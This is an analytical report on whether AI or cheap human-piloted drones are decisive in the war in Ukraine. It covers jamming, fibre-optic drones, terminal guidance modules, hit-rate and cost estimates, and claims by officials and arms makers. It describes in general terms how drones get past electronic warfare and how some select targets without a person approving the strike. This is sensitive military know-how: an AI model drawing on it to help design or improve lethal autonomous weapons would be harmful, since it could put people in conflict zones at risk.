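# Is AI transforming the war in Ukraine, or are cheap human-piloted drones decisive?

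## How do drones get past jamming, and what does AI guidance add?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on small drones for much of their killing. The most common attack drone is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a cheap quadcopter that a pilot steers by live video, usually straight into the target. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. As drone use has grown, both armies have expanded their electronic warfare, jamming or faking the radio and satellite signals that drones need for control, video and navigation.

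Ukrainian officials, and technology companies such as the American data firm Palantir and the German drone maker Helsing, say AI is transforming the war. Analysts such as Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington have put more weight on cheap drones with human pilots, on jamming, artillery and infantry, and on how well each army organises all of these. The debate often confuses the question of whether drones are deciding the war with the question of whether AI is what makes them so effective. If people pilot nearly all the drones that do the damage, drones could be deciding the war with hardly any AI on board.

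"Decisive" also has several meanings. It can mean that drones cause most of the losses, which is probably true. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent put the share of casualties from small drones at around 80%. It can mean that drones stop either army from advancing, which is harder to establish because infantry and artillery stop attacks as well. A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* gave drones only part of the credit for Ukraine's better results in 2026 and gave more to their integration with infantry and artillery. Or it can mean that drones win the war for one side. Drones might well stop both armies from advancing and so prevent either from winning. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers list the growing difficulty of manoeuvre among the war's main trends, and armies that cannot manoeuvre have trouble finishing a war.

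All of these claims depend on drones continuing to reach their targets, which they may not. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (November 2025), the Hudson Institute's Fried doubted that aerial drones would stay dominant for long, because countermeasures develop so quickly. Jamming is the most important countermeasure over the front line.

### One attack, from launch to impact

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. His account, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), is a good corrective to the strike videos on social media.

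An attack starts with a request from higher command. The pilot wears goggles, and a navigator watches video from reconnaissance drones and gives the pilot directions aloud, because the FPV drone has no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation. About a quarter of the drones have a fault that keeps them on the ground. Up to a dozen teams may share a handful of frequencies, so the crew sometimes waits half an hour for a free one, and it can wait for hours when Ukraine's own jammers are running.

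A drone in flight depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other sending video back. Both weaken with distance. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, and once the noise at the receiver is about as strong as the signal, the receiver cannot separate them. Jamming is easier near the target, where the drone may be several kilometres from its pilot but only a few hundred metres from the jammer. According to CSIS, Russia protects valuable equipment with portable jammers that create a bubble of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and uses larger stations with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas.

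Terrain also breaks the link. The signals need a more or less clear line between pilot and drone, and a hill or tall building blocks it. The point where the ground gets in the way is called the radio horizon. A drone with good contact at altitude therefore begins to lose it as it dives, with the pilot up to 10 kilometres away. Pilots sometimes get round this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it in, but this is much less precise, which matters when the target is as small as a doorway. CSIS reports that the signal can also lag by two to three seconds, in which time a truck doing 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres.

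The radio link is at its worst in the last few hundred metres, just when the pilot needs it. In Jajcay's tally, 43% of sorties ended with the drone hitting the intended target and exploding. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. In about 10%, the drone hit but the charge failed to go off. The 43% leaves out missions that the team declined in advance because of weather, faults or jamming; with those included, success falls to between 20 and 30%. The figures cover one team in one sector with heavy fighting, but unlike most published hit rates, they come from a running count with a stated definition of a hit.

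Even the hits overstate what the FPVs contributed, because most were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already struck. In fewer than 10% of sorties, the FPV did something no other weapon could have done.

Crews can partly counter jamming by hovering a second drone between pilot and target to relay the signal. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, reported that crews and jammers keep changing frequencies in response to each other, and that larger drones are increasingly used to carry FPVs towards the front. These methods maintain the radio link a little longer. Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance both remove the need for a radio link, at least at the end of the flight.

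### A cable in place of the radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot still receives video when the drone is close to the ground or behind a hill. Crews do not have to wait for a free radio frequency. The drone also saves the power that a radio transmitter would use, and some crews land one beside a road and leave it there for hours until a vehicle passes.

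The drawbacks of fibre-optic drones are mostly physical. The spool adds weight to a drone that can lift only a kilogram or two, so each extra kilometre of cable leaves less capacity for explosives or battery. The Ukrainian maker F-Drones advertises a small model with a one-kilogram payload and a range of six kilometres on fibre (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). Bigger drones can carry longer spools, but Jajcay wrote in mid-2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model of similar range. The fibre can snag on any obstacle, and the pilot risks tangling it by circling a target or doubling back. Jajcay never flew one himself, but several of the pilots he spoke to were actively resisting them.

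Russia fielded these drones in numbers first, during 2024. Ukraine built up production more slowly, and in Jajcay's time its units were chronically short of them. Russia still has one supply advantage. China has over 60% of the world's optical-fibre capacity and works with Russia on fibre-optic drones, according to *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅* (2026), a July report from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

Still, Ukraine seems to have caught up. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that fibre-optic models make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. For the whole front, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the fibre-optic share in April at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but it gave no source, so those numbers deserve little weight.

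In April, DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, relayed a *New York Times* estimate that jamming makes roughly 90% of Ukrainian FPVs crash before they reach their targets. That cannot be true of FPVs in general if anything like a third of them fly on cable, though it might be true of radio drones in the most heavily jammed places. The estimate is also about three times the rate in Jajcay's tally, but his team at least sometimes didn't fly when it knew the jammers were on.

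None of this needs AI. A fibre-optic drone has a person flying it until it explodes.

### Terminal guidance, step by step

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight, so the attack can continue if the drone loses its link to the pilot. CSIS watched several Ukrainian systems or heard them described, and they work in much the same way.

The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and looks for a target in the video, with an enlarged view to help. When the pilot sees one and flips a switch to lock on, a box appears around the target on the screen. In the module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network (a program that has learned from example images) keeps redrawing the target's outline. The software corrects the course as the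 target drifts off centre. The drone continues towards the target if the radio link fails, but if the link still works, the pilot of a drone with VGI-9, another widely used system, can nudge it towards a weaker part of the vehicle.

Tracking quality varies. Simpler software locks on to a patch of pixels, and a shadow or tree passing across the patch can break the lock. Better software recognises the object itself and can find it again after losing it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment from the American Institute for the Study of War, traces work on this kind of machine vision in both Russia and Ukraine back to at least mid-2023.

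With AI guidance, a pilot can lock on to a target from outside the 200 to 300 metre range of a portable jammer. DroneXL gives the length of the self-guided phase as about 400 yards according to the *Times* and 500 metres according to The Fourth Law's specifications, and CSIS reports target recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat. Wide-area jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found a target. VGI-9's cruise mode partly addresses this by holding height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the far side of the jamming. Helsing's drones still had trouble with jamming despite being equipped with AI.

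AI guidance also makes up for pilots' lack of skill, which may matter as much as getting past jamming. A standard Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks, and Jajcay had a low opinion of the results. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

AI guidance is limited by the drone's cheap camera and small computer. Fog, rain, snow and darkness all degrade the image. Winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours, and the few FPVs with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model. Many drones still use low-resolution analogue video, and fitting a guidance module can mean replacing the camera. Inflatable tanks and good camouflage fool the software as well as people, so developers have to keep retraining it on new footage. Moving targets are difficult, especially when they cross the drone's path or come straight at it. Makers advertise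 success against vehicles at 64 or even 80 km/h, but CSIS still listed fast-moving targets among the problems holding the technology back in 2025. Accuracy is also rough, with users expecting a hit within a "reasonable radius", which will often disable a tank without destroying it.

Jamming of satellite navigation is a separate problem with its own AI remedy. It hardly affects basic FPV drones, which have no satellite receiver, but drones that fly far behind the front need to know where they are. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the defence ministry's account that onboard software locates these drones by comparing the roads, rivers and contours in the camera image with stored satellite pictures. Mid-range strikes, on supply vehicles and depots roughly 30 to 200 kilometres behind the front, expanded sharply in 2026.

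### How much does guidance raise the hit rate?

The most widely quoted comparison is from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, so that one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, not from tests that held crews, targets and weather constant. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, but its ranges allow anything from three and a half times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). The baseline is also for ordinary pilots. CSIS heard that highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50% by hand, so reaching 70 to 80% would improve their success rate by a factor of roughly one and a half to two and a half.

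Jajcay's tally allows a rough check of the CSIS range. Jamming and interference ended about 37% of his team's sorties. If a device had prevented all of those failures, and those flights had then gone as well as the others, the hit rate would have been 43 out of 63, or about 68%. That is close to the bottom of the CSIS range, so 70% is plausible, particularly if the software also corrects pilots' mistakes. But even with this idealised device, the hit rate would be only 1.6 times the 43% the team was already achieving.

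The Fourth Law claims larger gains. CSIS put the price of the company's module at $50 to $100, and DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) put it at about $70. The DroneXL article traced the company's best-known result, a fourfold rise in success from 20% to 80%, to preliminary data from a single brigade. The company claims more generally that success rises two- to fivefold for 10 to 20% more cost, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. These are the seller's figures and may be honest, but a fourfold gain is possible only for a unit whose success rate starts at 25% or below.

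In September 2026 the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, tested drones with machine vision. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) called it the first large trial of the technology under one scenario with set criteria. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Makers had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven makers passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

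That is decent evidence that the basic function works against a moving vehicle, but thin evidence for any particular hit rate, since seven makers with three attempts each made at most 21 flights. A system that hit half the time would have an even chance of passing a test that required two hits in three attempts. If all seven had hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would have been one in 16, so the true hit rate that day was probably better than half. The announced conditions did not include jamming, decoys or bad weather. The drones were also fairly large, at over 10 inches and carrying at least two kilograms, according to Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*. The ministry added that a person still decides whether to use the weapon.

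### What a hit costs

A guidance module needs to raise the hit rate by much less than fourfold to justify its price. The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the hit rate, which here means the share of launched drones that strike their target. The figures below are illustrative. The $500 is roughly what Jajcay gives for the materiel in one sortie, and the fibre-optic row uses his estimate that 10 kilometres of cable doubles the price.

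| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio FPV | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| With $50 module | $550 | 22% | $2,500 |
| With $50 module | $550 | 40% | $1,375 |
| With $50 module | $550 | 80% | $688 |
| Fibre-optic | $1,000 | 40% | $2,500 |

The module adds a tenth to the drone's price, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a tenth, from 20% to 22%. If the module cost $100, the hit rate would have to reach 24%. An army could discount nearly everything The Fourth Law says about its product and still have reason to buy it. Cable needs a much larger improvement, because a drone that costs twice as much must hit twice as often. For a team like Jajcay's, that would mean going from 43% to 86%. On these numbers, cable makes sense mainly where jamming has made radio drones' hit rates very low, or where a target is worth far more than the drone.

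The calculation leaves out the crew's time and danger, which favour weapons that hit on the first attempt. It also does not show that an FPV drone is the best value for money. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and Jajcay could not remember a single FPV strike on a target beyond mortar range.

### How many drones have it?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's output. *The Fourth Law*, by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that Vyriy Drone, one of the country's largest FPV makers, and a company also called The Fourth Law announced large-scale production of FPVs with terminal guidance in September 2025. It adds that The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, so by June 2026 at the latest. In August 2026 the ministry still described machine vision and AI on every front-line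 drone as a strategic aim, and its online marketplace had 46 such products, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою*.

Use of AI guidance has grown fast. The ministry said in September that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the starting figure. The rise could have been from 1% of hits to 10%, or from 5% to 50%. The ministry seems to prefer publishing growth rates and product counts over the share of hits that used AI guidance.

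The military journalist David Axe wrote in July that Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem, for FPVs from 2025 and for mid-range drones from 2026 (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). He may be right about mid-range drones, which fly much too far for the cables that FPVs use. But the National Guard's purchases cast doubt on his claim about FPVs. If a $50 module had dealt with jamming, it is hard to see why the Guard would go from a fifth to 70% cable-guided drones, which cost more, snag on trees and cannot turn round. Perhaps its pilots want a clear picture while they search for a target, which terminal guidance does not give them, or perhaps the modules work less well under fire than on a test range.

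## What have Ukrainian officials and technology companies claimed, and what does the record show?

Much of the defence ministry's enthusiasm for AI came from Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the ministry for the first half of 2026. He, Palantir, Helsing and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt have made the best-known claims that AI is changing the war. All of them have money or reputation at stake. They may still be right, and they know things that outsiders don't, but it is worth checking what each of them counted.

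### Mykhailo Fedorov

Fedorov ran a digital advertising business before managing social media advertising for Volodymyr Zelensky's 2019 presidential campaign. He became minister for digital transformation that August, aged 28, first deputy prime minister in July 2025, and defence minister in January 2026. Zelensky dismissed him that July and gave no public reason, as Livingstone reported in *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up* (2026). One Kyiv analyst pointed to friction with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi.

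On 1 September Fedorov announced a fund for Ukrainian defence technology, whose "first key investor" would be Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov secures Palantir CEO investment for his new fund* (2026). Later that month Fedorov told a technology conference in Lviv that he was launching an "Army of Robots", and wrote that "drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes". YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) links the robot project to the company that Karp is backing. So Fedorov was raising money for military robots when he gave the 95% figure.

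Fedorov had earlier used the 95% figure for losses rather than strikes. In an interview published on 31 July, he said that drones caused about 95% of Russian losses along the front, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. An FPV that hits a truck already wrecked by a mortar adds a strike but no new loss, and most of the hits in Jajcay's tally were second strikes. Drones also film their own attacks, so their hits are easier to count than those of artillery. The Kyiv Independent's estimate of around 80% of casualties may be closer to the truth, but on any of these figures drones do most of the damage.

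None of the numbers measures AI use. The 95% includes both drones that pilots steer over fibre-optic cable and drones with machine vision. The AI share was probably small at the start of 2026. Around then DroneXL, summarising a *New York Times* investigation by C.J. Chivers, reported that two Ukrainian suppliers, NORDA Dynamics and X-Drone, had delivered more than 80,000 AI modules and AI-equipped weapons. That is about 4% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built in 2024. Counting other makers' deliveries would raise the share, and spreading the deliveries over more than one year would lower it. The AI share has presumably risen a good deal since, given the growth in AI-guided hits during 2026.

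Fedorov does not really dispute this. In the July interview he described autonomous systems that attack targets as the next stage of the war. As a minister, he told Resilience Media that the ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones, which implies that many had neither.

Fedorov's most quoted remark is also about the future. *Enter the killer robots*, Kramer's May 2026 profile in the *New York Times*, quotes him as saying that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries with them "will be protected". Kramer described AI in Ukrainian weapons as "still in its infancy", and most useful for helping a pilot pick out something like a camouflaged tank. The comparison seems weak. Nuclear weapons protect the few countries that own them partly because they are so hard to build, whereas a guidance module can run on a hobbyist's computer board.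 Both sides are already working on machine vision, and it has not deterred either of them. Fedorov could reply that neither side has truly autonomous weapons yet, but in that case nothing in this war can confirm his claim.

Fedorov set deadlines for the Army of Robots. He said that a humanoid robot would strike a Russian soldier for the first time within six months, by late March 2027, and that robots and drones would take a Russian position without infantry within a year. The first jobs he listed for humanoids are much more modest: reloading a machine gun, changing a battery and installing a sensor.

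Some commanders told the *Times* that Fedorov's talk of a rapid move to unmanned fighting ignored conditions in the trenches. The dispute became public in April, when a unit called Skala lost four vehicles in an armoured assault near Pokrovsk. Fedorov's adviser Serhii Sternenko called such tactics a crime. Skala replied that it had gone in to save comrades and that Sternenko was welcome to enlist. Other officers were glad to have a minister who understood drones. Kyrylo Veres, whose K-2 brigade adopted FPVs early, said that "we don't have to explain anything" to Fedorov.

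Fedorov's best evidence may come from air defence. The Insider's *General AI* reports that during his six months as minister, Ukraine's interception rate for Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, rose from 83% to 91%. The share getting through fell by nearly half, from 17% to 9%. Some of the new interceptor drones use machine vision, but the overall rate also depends on guns, missiles, radar and human-piloted interceptors, so it is hard to know how much AI contributed to the improvement.

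### Palantir, Brave1 Dataroom and Delta

At a Palantir event in California in February 2023, Karp said that his company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", as Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters. A spokesperson added that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, among other things. In 2024, DefenseScoop quoted Karp as saying that Palantir's MetaConstellation had made Ukrainian targeting "like a factor of 20 better", which could mean twenty times as many targets or a twentieth of the time to find each one.

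By May 2026 he was claiming less. "Parts of that system are us," he said of Ukraine's targeting software, adding that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, which carried the interview in the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, described him as more cautious than before. According to the blog Events in Ukraine, he told a German audience that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for air defence and targeting, and that "we have no access".

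Karp's commercial interests may explain some of the change. In 2023 Palantir had just signed a £75 million deal with Britain's defence ministry, and claiming a decisive role in Ukraine was good advertising. German buyers worry about depending on an American company for sensitive military systems, so claiming a smaller role is now better for sales. If "no access" means that Palantir cannot see which targets Ukraine selects, Karp cannot count his company's share of them.

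Palantir's software mostly combines information from different sources. Satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports arrive in dozens of systems that often cannot exchange data, and commanders could wait hours or days for a usable overview. Palantir's platforms put the data in one place, where algorithms look for links, for example between a satellite image and a report of moving vehicles. MetaConstellation does this for satellite data and helps Ukrainian forces get recent images of a chosen area. Another Palantir product adds language models that answer officers' questions and suggest courses of action.

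The company also helps to plan strikes deep inside Russia. Fedorov listed this among their joint projects when Karp visited Kyiv in May, along with analysis of air attacks and AI processing of intelligence, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). Software is well suited to planning long-range raids because dozens of drones have to get past radars and air defences. PRISMA, a program used by Ukraine's military intelligence agency, uses data on where Russia intercepted earlier drones, looks for gaps in its defences and calculates thousands of new routes at a time. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA is built on Gotham, Palantir's main military platform, but The Insider found no official confirmation that Ukraine's forces use Gotham.

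All of this happens on servers and screens, mostly before a drone takes off, while terminal guidance happens on the drone itself. Either can be used without the other. A howitzer can shell a target that Palantir's software found, and an FPV drone with machine vision can attack a truck that a soldier spotted on an ordinary video feed. Even if Karp's 2023 claim was entirely true, people could still have been aiming every weapon.

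The claim probably isn't true of the small drones that now make most of the strikes. Ukraine has its own system for the front line, Delta, which it began developing in 2016, six years before Karp's first wartime visit. Delta shows both armies' positions on a live map that soldiers can open on a phone or tablet. One module, Vezha, collects video from Ukrainian drones and analyses it with AI. Another passes targets between neighbouring units, and a third tracks drone crews' launch sites, routes and tasks. Events in Ukraine suggests that Palantir probably serves the higher levels of planning and Delta the tactical level, which fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. If so, Palantir may contribute to many of the most valuable strikes, such as those on Russian industry, but to only a small share of the total.

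Palantir and Ukrainian defence institutions built Brave1 Dataroom, launched in January 2026, as a secure platform where companies can train AI models on real combat data. In May Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were using it to train more than 80 models, but he did not say how many had reached the front. The models are for detecting and intercepting aerial targets, so they have little bearing on whether AI is guiding attacks on soldiers and vehicles.

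For ground targets, the more relevant platform is the defence ministry's own Avengers Labs, which draws mostly on Delta. The Insider reports that its library holds around five million annotated frames, but Kramer says five million annotated videos. A one-minute video contains well over a thousand frames, so one description is very wrong, and frames seems the likelier unit. Foreign companies that train on the data must give Ukraine the resulting models. About 20 had expressed interest by May.

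Outsiders cannot check Palantir's share of the targeting or how often its software misidentifies targets. Checking its share would require a log of which system found each target first, who approved the attack and whether it succeeded, and no army at war is going to publish one. Ukraine has kept expanding its work with Palantir for four years, which is decent evidence that it values the company's help, but this does not support claims like "most" or "a factor of 20".

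### Helsing

Helsing's claims are easier to test because it sells a physical drone, and observers can see whether it takes off. Investors valued the company, founded in 2021, at about €12 billion in June 2025. It advertises its HX-2 as an AI-equipped drone that resists jamming and can hit targets up to 100 kilometres away.

Under a 2024 deal, Helsing was to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 drones, an earlier and simpler model than the HX-2, made with a Ukrainian manufacturer. It had delivered 1,950 by July 2025. In February 2025 it announced another order, for 6,000 HX-2s. Germany pays for these drones, so the size of the orders reflects German decisions at least as much as demand at the front.

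In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. About 40% of Helsing's HF-1 drones delivered to Ukraine were still in its inventory, which would be roughly 800 drones. Kyiv Post relayed that only 25% of the company's HX-2s launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. According to the presentation, both models lacked the AI components needed for terminal guidance, mid-flight software and visual target acquisition, all of which they were supposed to have. Three of the five people familiar with the drones who spoke to Bloomberg said that jamming near the front cut the links to human operators, according to Kutielieva and Balachuk in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*.

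If the presentation was right, the jamming trouble is poor evidence against AI guidance, because the expensive drones that failed were flying without it and relied on human pilots and radio links.

Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of launch failures. It later called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified", and said that Ukraine had cleared the HX-2 for front-line use and its army had ordered more than 1,000, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. This contradicts Bloomberg's report less than it seems to, because an army can hold off on further orders while more than 1,000 drones are already on order. The German ministry said that its management had not reviewed or approved the presentation, which is not the same as saying it was wrong. However, the published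 accounts do not give the number of drones behind the 25%, and one launch in four attempts would be much weaker evidence than 50 in 200.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), published in July, provides newer evidence, with photographs of a crew testing the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March. The motor failed to start on the first attempt. The drone took off on the second, but clouds moved in, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the flight. On the next mission, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck and had reconnaissance video of the hit.

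By then the HX-2 could find targets itself, and it flew on autonomously once the pilot had confirmed one. Either Helsing had added at least some of the missing AI since November, or the presentation had been wrong about it. The software still could not tell whether a target was already destroyed. The crew's commander said the drone, like most others, was vulnerable to electronic warfare.

In January, Helsing called the hit rate of the HX-2's first flights "encouraging". It later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the current hit rate. If both statements are true, Helsing based its January claim on very few flights.

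The HF-1 has a more credible endorsement, from Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, who uses the drones and does not sell them. He said that it did poorly at first, that Helsing responded to complaints, and that it has since hit more than 50% of targets in the Pokrovsk area. But the share of targets hit can be higher than the share of drones that hit. If a crew sends two drones at each target and each has a 30% chance of hitting, it will hit 51% of its targets. Karpyuk may have meant the share of drones, in which case the HF-1 does somewhat better than the FPVs in Jajcay's tally, but it would still be unclear how much AI contributed.

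### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He calls the war in Ukraine one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He also founded Perennial Autonomy, which supplies Ukraine with drones and was previously called White Stork, Project Eagle and Swift Beat. His venture fund, D3, invests in Ukrainian weapons.

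A company sales pamphlet described by DroneXL lists planned production of over 6,000 of its Hornet strike drones a month, and The Insider puts the price at $10,000 to $11,000 each. At that price, the planned Hornet production alone would be worth more than $60 million a month.

Schmidt argues that sensors let each army see nearly everything that moves near the front. Large numbers of cheap drones can attack whatever the sensors find, and losing a drone hardly matters if a factory can replace it quickly. Because jamming keeps cutting pilots' links to their drones, he expects drones to operate more autonomously, with people supervising and intervening when necessary. Armies with more autonomous drones would have the advantage.

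The record supports the part of Schmidt's claim about cheapness and numbers. The Insider cites FPV drones as proof that his approach works because they seriously damage much more expensive equipment. But people steer most FPVs, so their success is evidence for cheap drones and hardly for autonomous ones. Jamming does not necessarily lead to autonomy either, as the National Guard's heavy use of fibre-optic drones shows. Schmidt's case for autonomy is stronger further behind the front, where the Hornet flies and a cable cannot reach. Even there, "cheap" is relative, since a Hornet costs about 20 times as much as the FPV sorties Jajcay priced, although it carries a bigger payload much farther.

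He also said at Stanford that AI weapons could make invasion by land "essentially impossible". That hasn't happened yet. Russian troops were still advancing in the Donbas when DW visited the Helsing crew, despite the drones on both sides.

The most striking claim about Schmidt's own products is that the Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance, has a hit rate of over 70%. DroneXL opened its article by reporting that rate for his AI drones in Ukraine, and only further down attributed it to the sales pamphlet, which Chivers had obtained. The figure roughly matches the CSIS estimate, but that estimate also came partly from manufacturers, so the agreement adds little evidence.

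By spring 2025 Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights. If the company published the result of each flight and said what it counted as a hit, that would be enough to estimate the hit rate to within about three percentage points. Even a direct hit may not stop a vehicle. In April 2025 a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee hit it, and stopped only when a second one did.

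The evidence that the Bumblebee resists jamming is better, because it comes from the Russian side. A Russian drone centre examined a downed one and concluded that it could operate "in total radio silence". In a 49-page analysis, another Russian organisation found "no effective countermeasures" and expected none soon. The author may have wanted to alarm his superiors so that they would fund countermeasures, but he had no reason to help Schmidt's sales. Soldiers near Kupiansk and Kharkiv also reported that jamming seemed not to affect these drones and that they had to shoot them down.

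Fedorov said Schmidt's Merops interceptor had hit rates "as high as 95%", which describes the best results and could be far above the average. He was not a neutral source, because his government wanted more of the interceptors and was offering foreign partners combat data to improve their products.

Schmidt's engineers told Ukrainians that a person has to designate the target before a Bumblebee attacks. By that account, the drone is much less independent than some of the publicity suggests.

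## How much do the drones decide for themselves?

People use "autonomous" for a Bumblebee drone that flies itself at a target a person has chosen, a long-range drone that finds its own way to fixed coordinates, and a drone that picks its own targets. It helps to split an attack into four jobs that software can take over from a person. In the table, the Tyuvik, V2U and Molniya are small Russian attack drones, and the Geran-5 is a jet-powered drone that Ukrainians class with the Shaheds.

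| Job | What the software does | What a person still does | Drones reported to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Works out the drone's position from pictures of the ground | Picks the destination | Geran-5, Ukraine's long-range drones |
| Spotting | Marks possible targets in the video | Picks one of them | Hornet, HX-2 |
| Following | Keeps the drone on course for a target, even a moving one | Picks the target first | FPVs with guidance modules, Tyuvik, Bumblebee |
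| Choosing | Picks a target and attacks it | Sets the search area and the types of object to attack | V2U, some Molniyas, possibly the Hornet |

Software doesn't have to take over these jobs in order. An FPV with a $50 module can follow a truck but may be unable to spot one. Once a drone can do both, choosing a target takes little extra programming. If the software already ranks targets for an operator, a programmer only has to let it attack the top one without waiting for the operator. In *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a small technical step. He was discussing Saker, a Ukrainian company that said its drone had already made a few autonomous attacks, though nobody had verified them. In November 2026, a study of Russian weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet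 AIN found that existing hardware and software could run the whole sequence with no operator.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets, because two drones that look identical can differ by a few lines of code.

### The position in mid-2025

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither army had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Most of the AI drones the two sides were fielding tracked targets that people had chosen. Russia's Tyuvik, which went into serial production that May, homes in on a target its operator has picked. The better-known Russian Lancet-3 also had a lock-on mode, but footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said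 FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

Drones have become much better at following targets since then, and systems from six of seven makers locked on from at least that distance in the Ukrainian ministry's September 2026 trial. Most of the ministry's tenfold rise in AI-guided hits probably also came from drones following targets, because its rules still require a person to verify the target.

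There was some evidence in 2025 that drones chose their own targets, but it was thinner. The Institute's paper described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without anyone approving the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. That is a lot for a test, but Ukraine alone had been building more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024, so "not at scale" was a fair description.

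Ukraine's most ambitious claims were harder to assess. Fedorov said that a new "mother drone" could carry two FPVs up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously, but the Institute considered it unclear how autonomous it really was. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of three drones that decided among themselves when to strike. They were already flying towards a Russian position, so the software may have chosen only the timing.

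### Who picks the Hornet's targets?

Accounts conflict on how much the Hornet, the mid-range strike drone from Schmidt's company, decides for itself. According to The Insider, its software compares the camera image with reference pictures of military equipment. It looks for details such as size, tracks, V and Z markings and the black number plates of Russian military vehicles. It then ranks what it has found and offers options to the operator, who confirms one. But the same article reports that a Hornet that loses contact with its base selects a target and attacks on its own.

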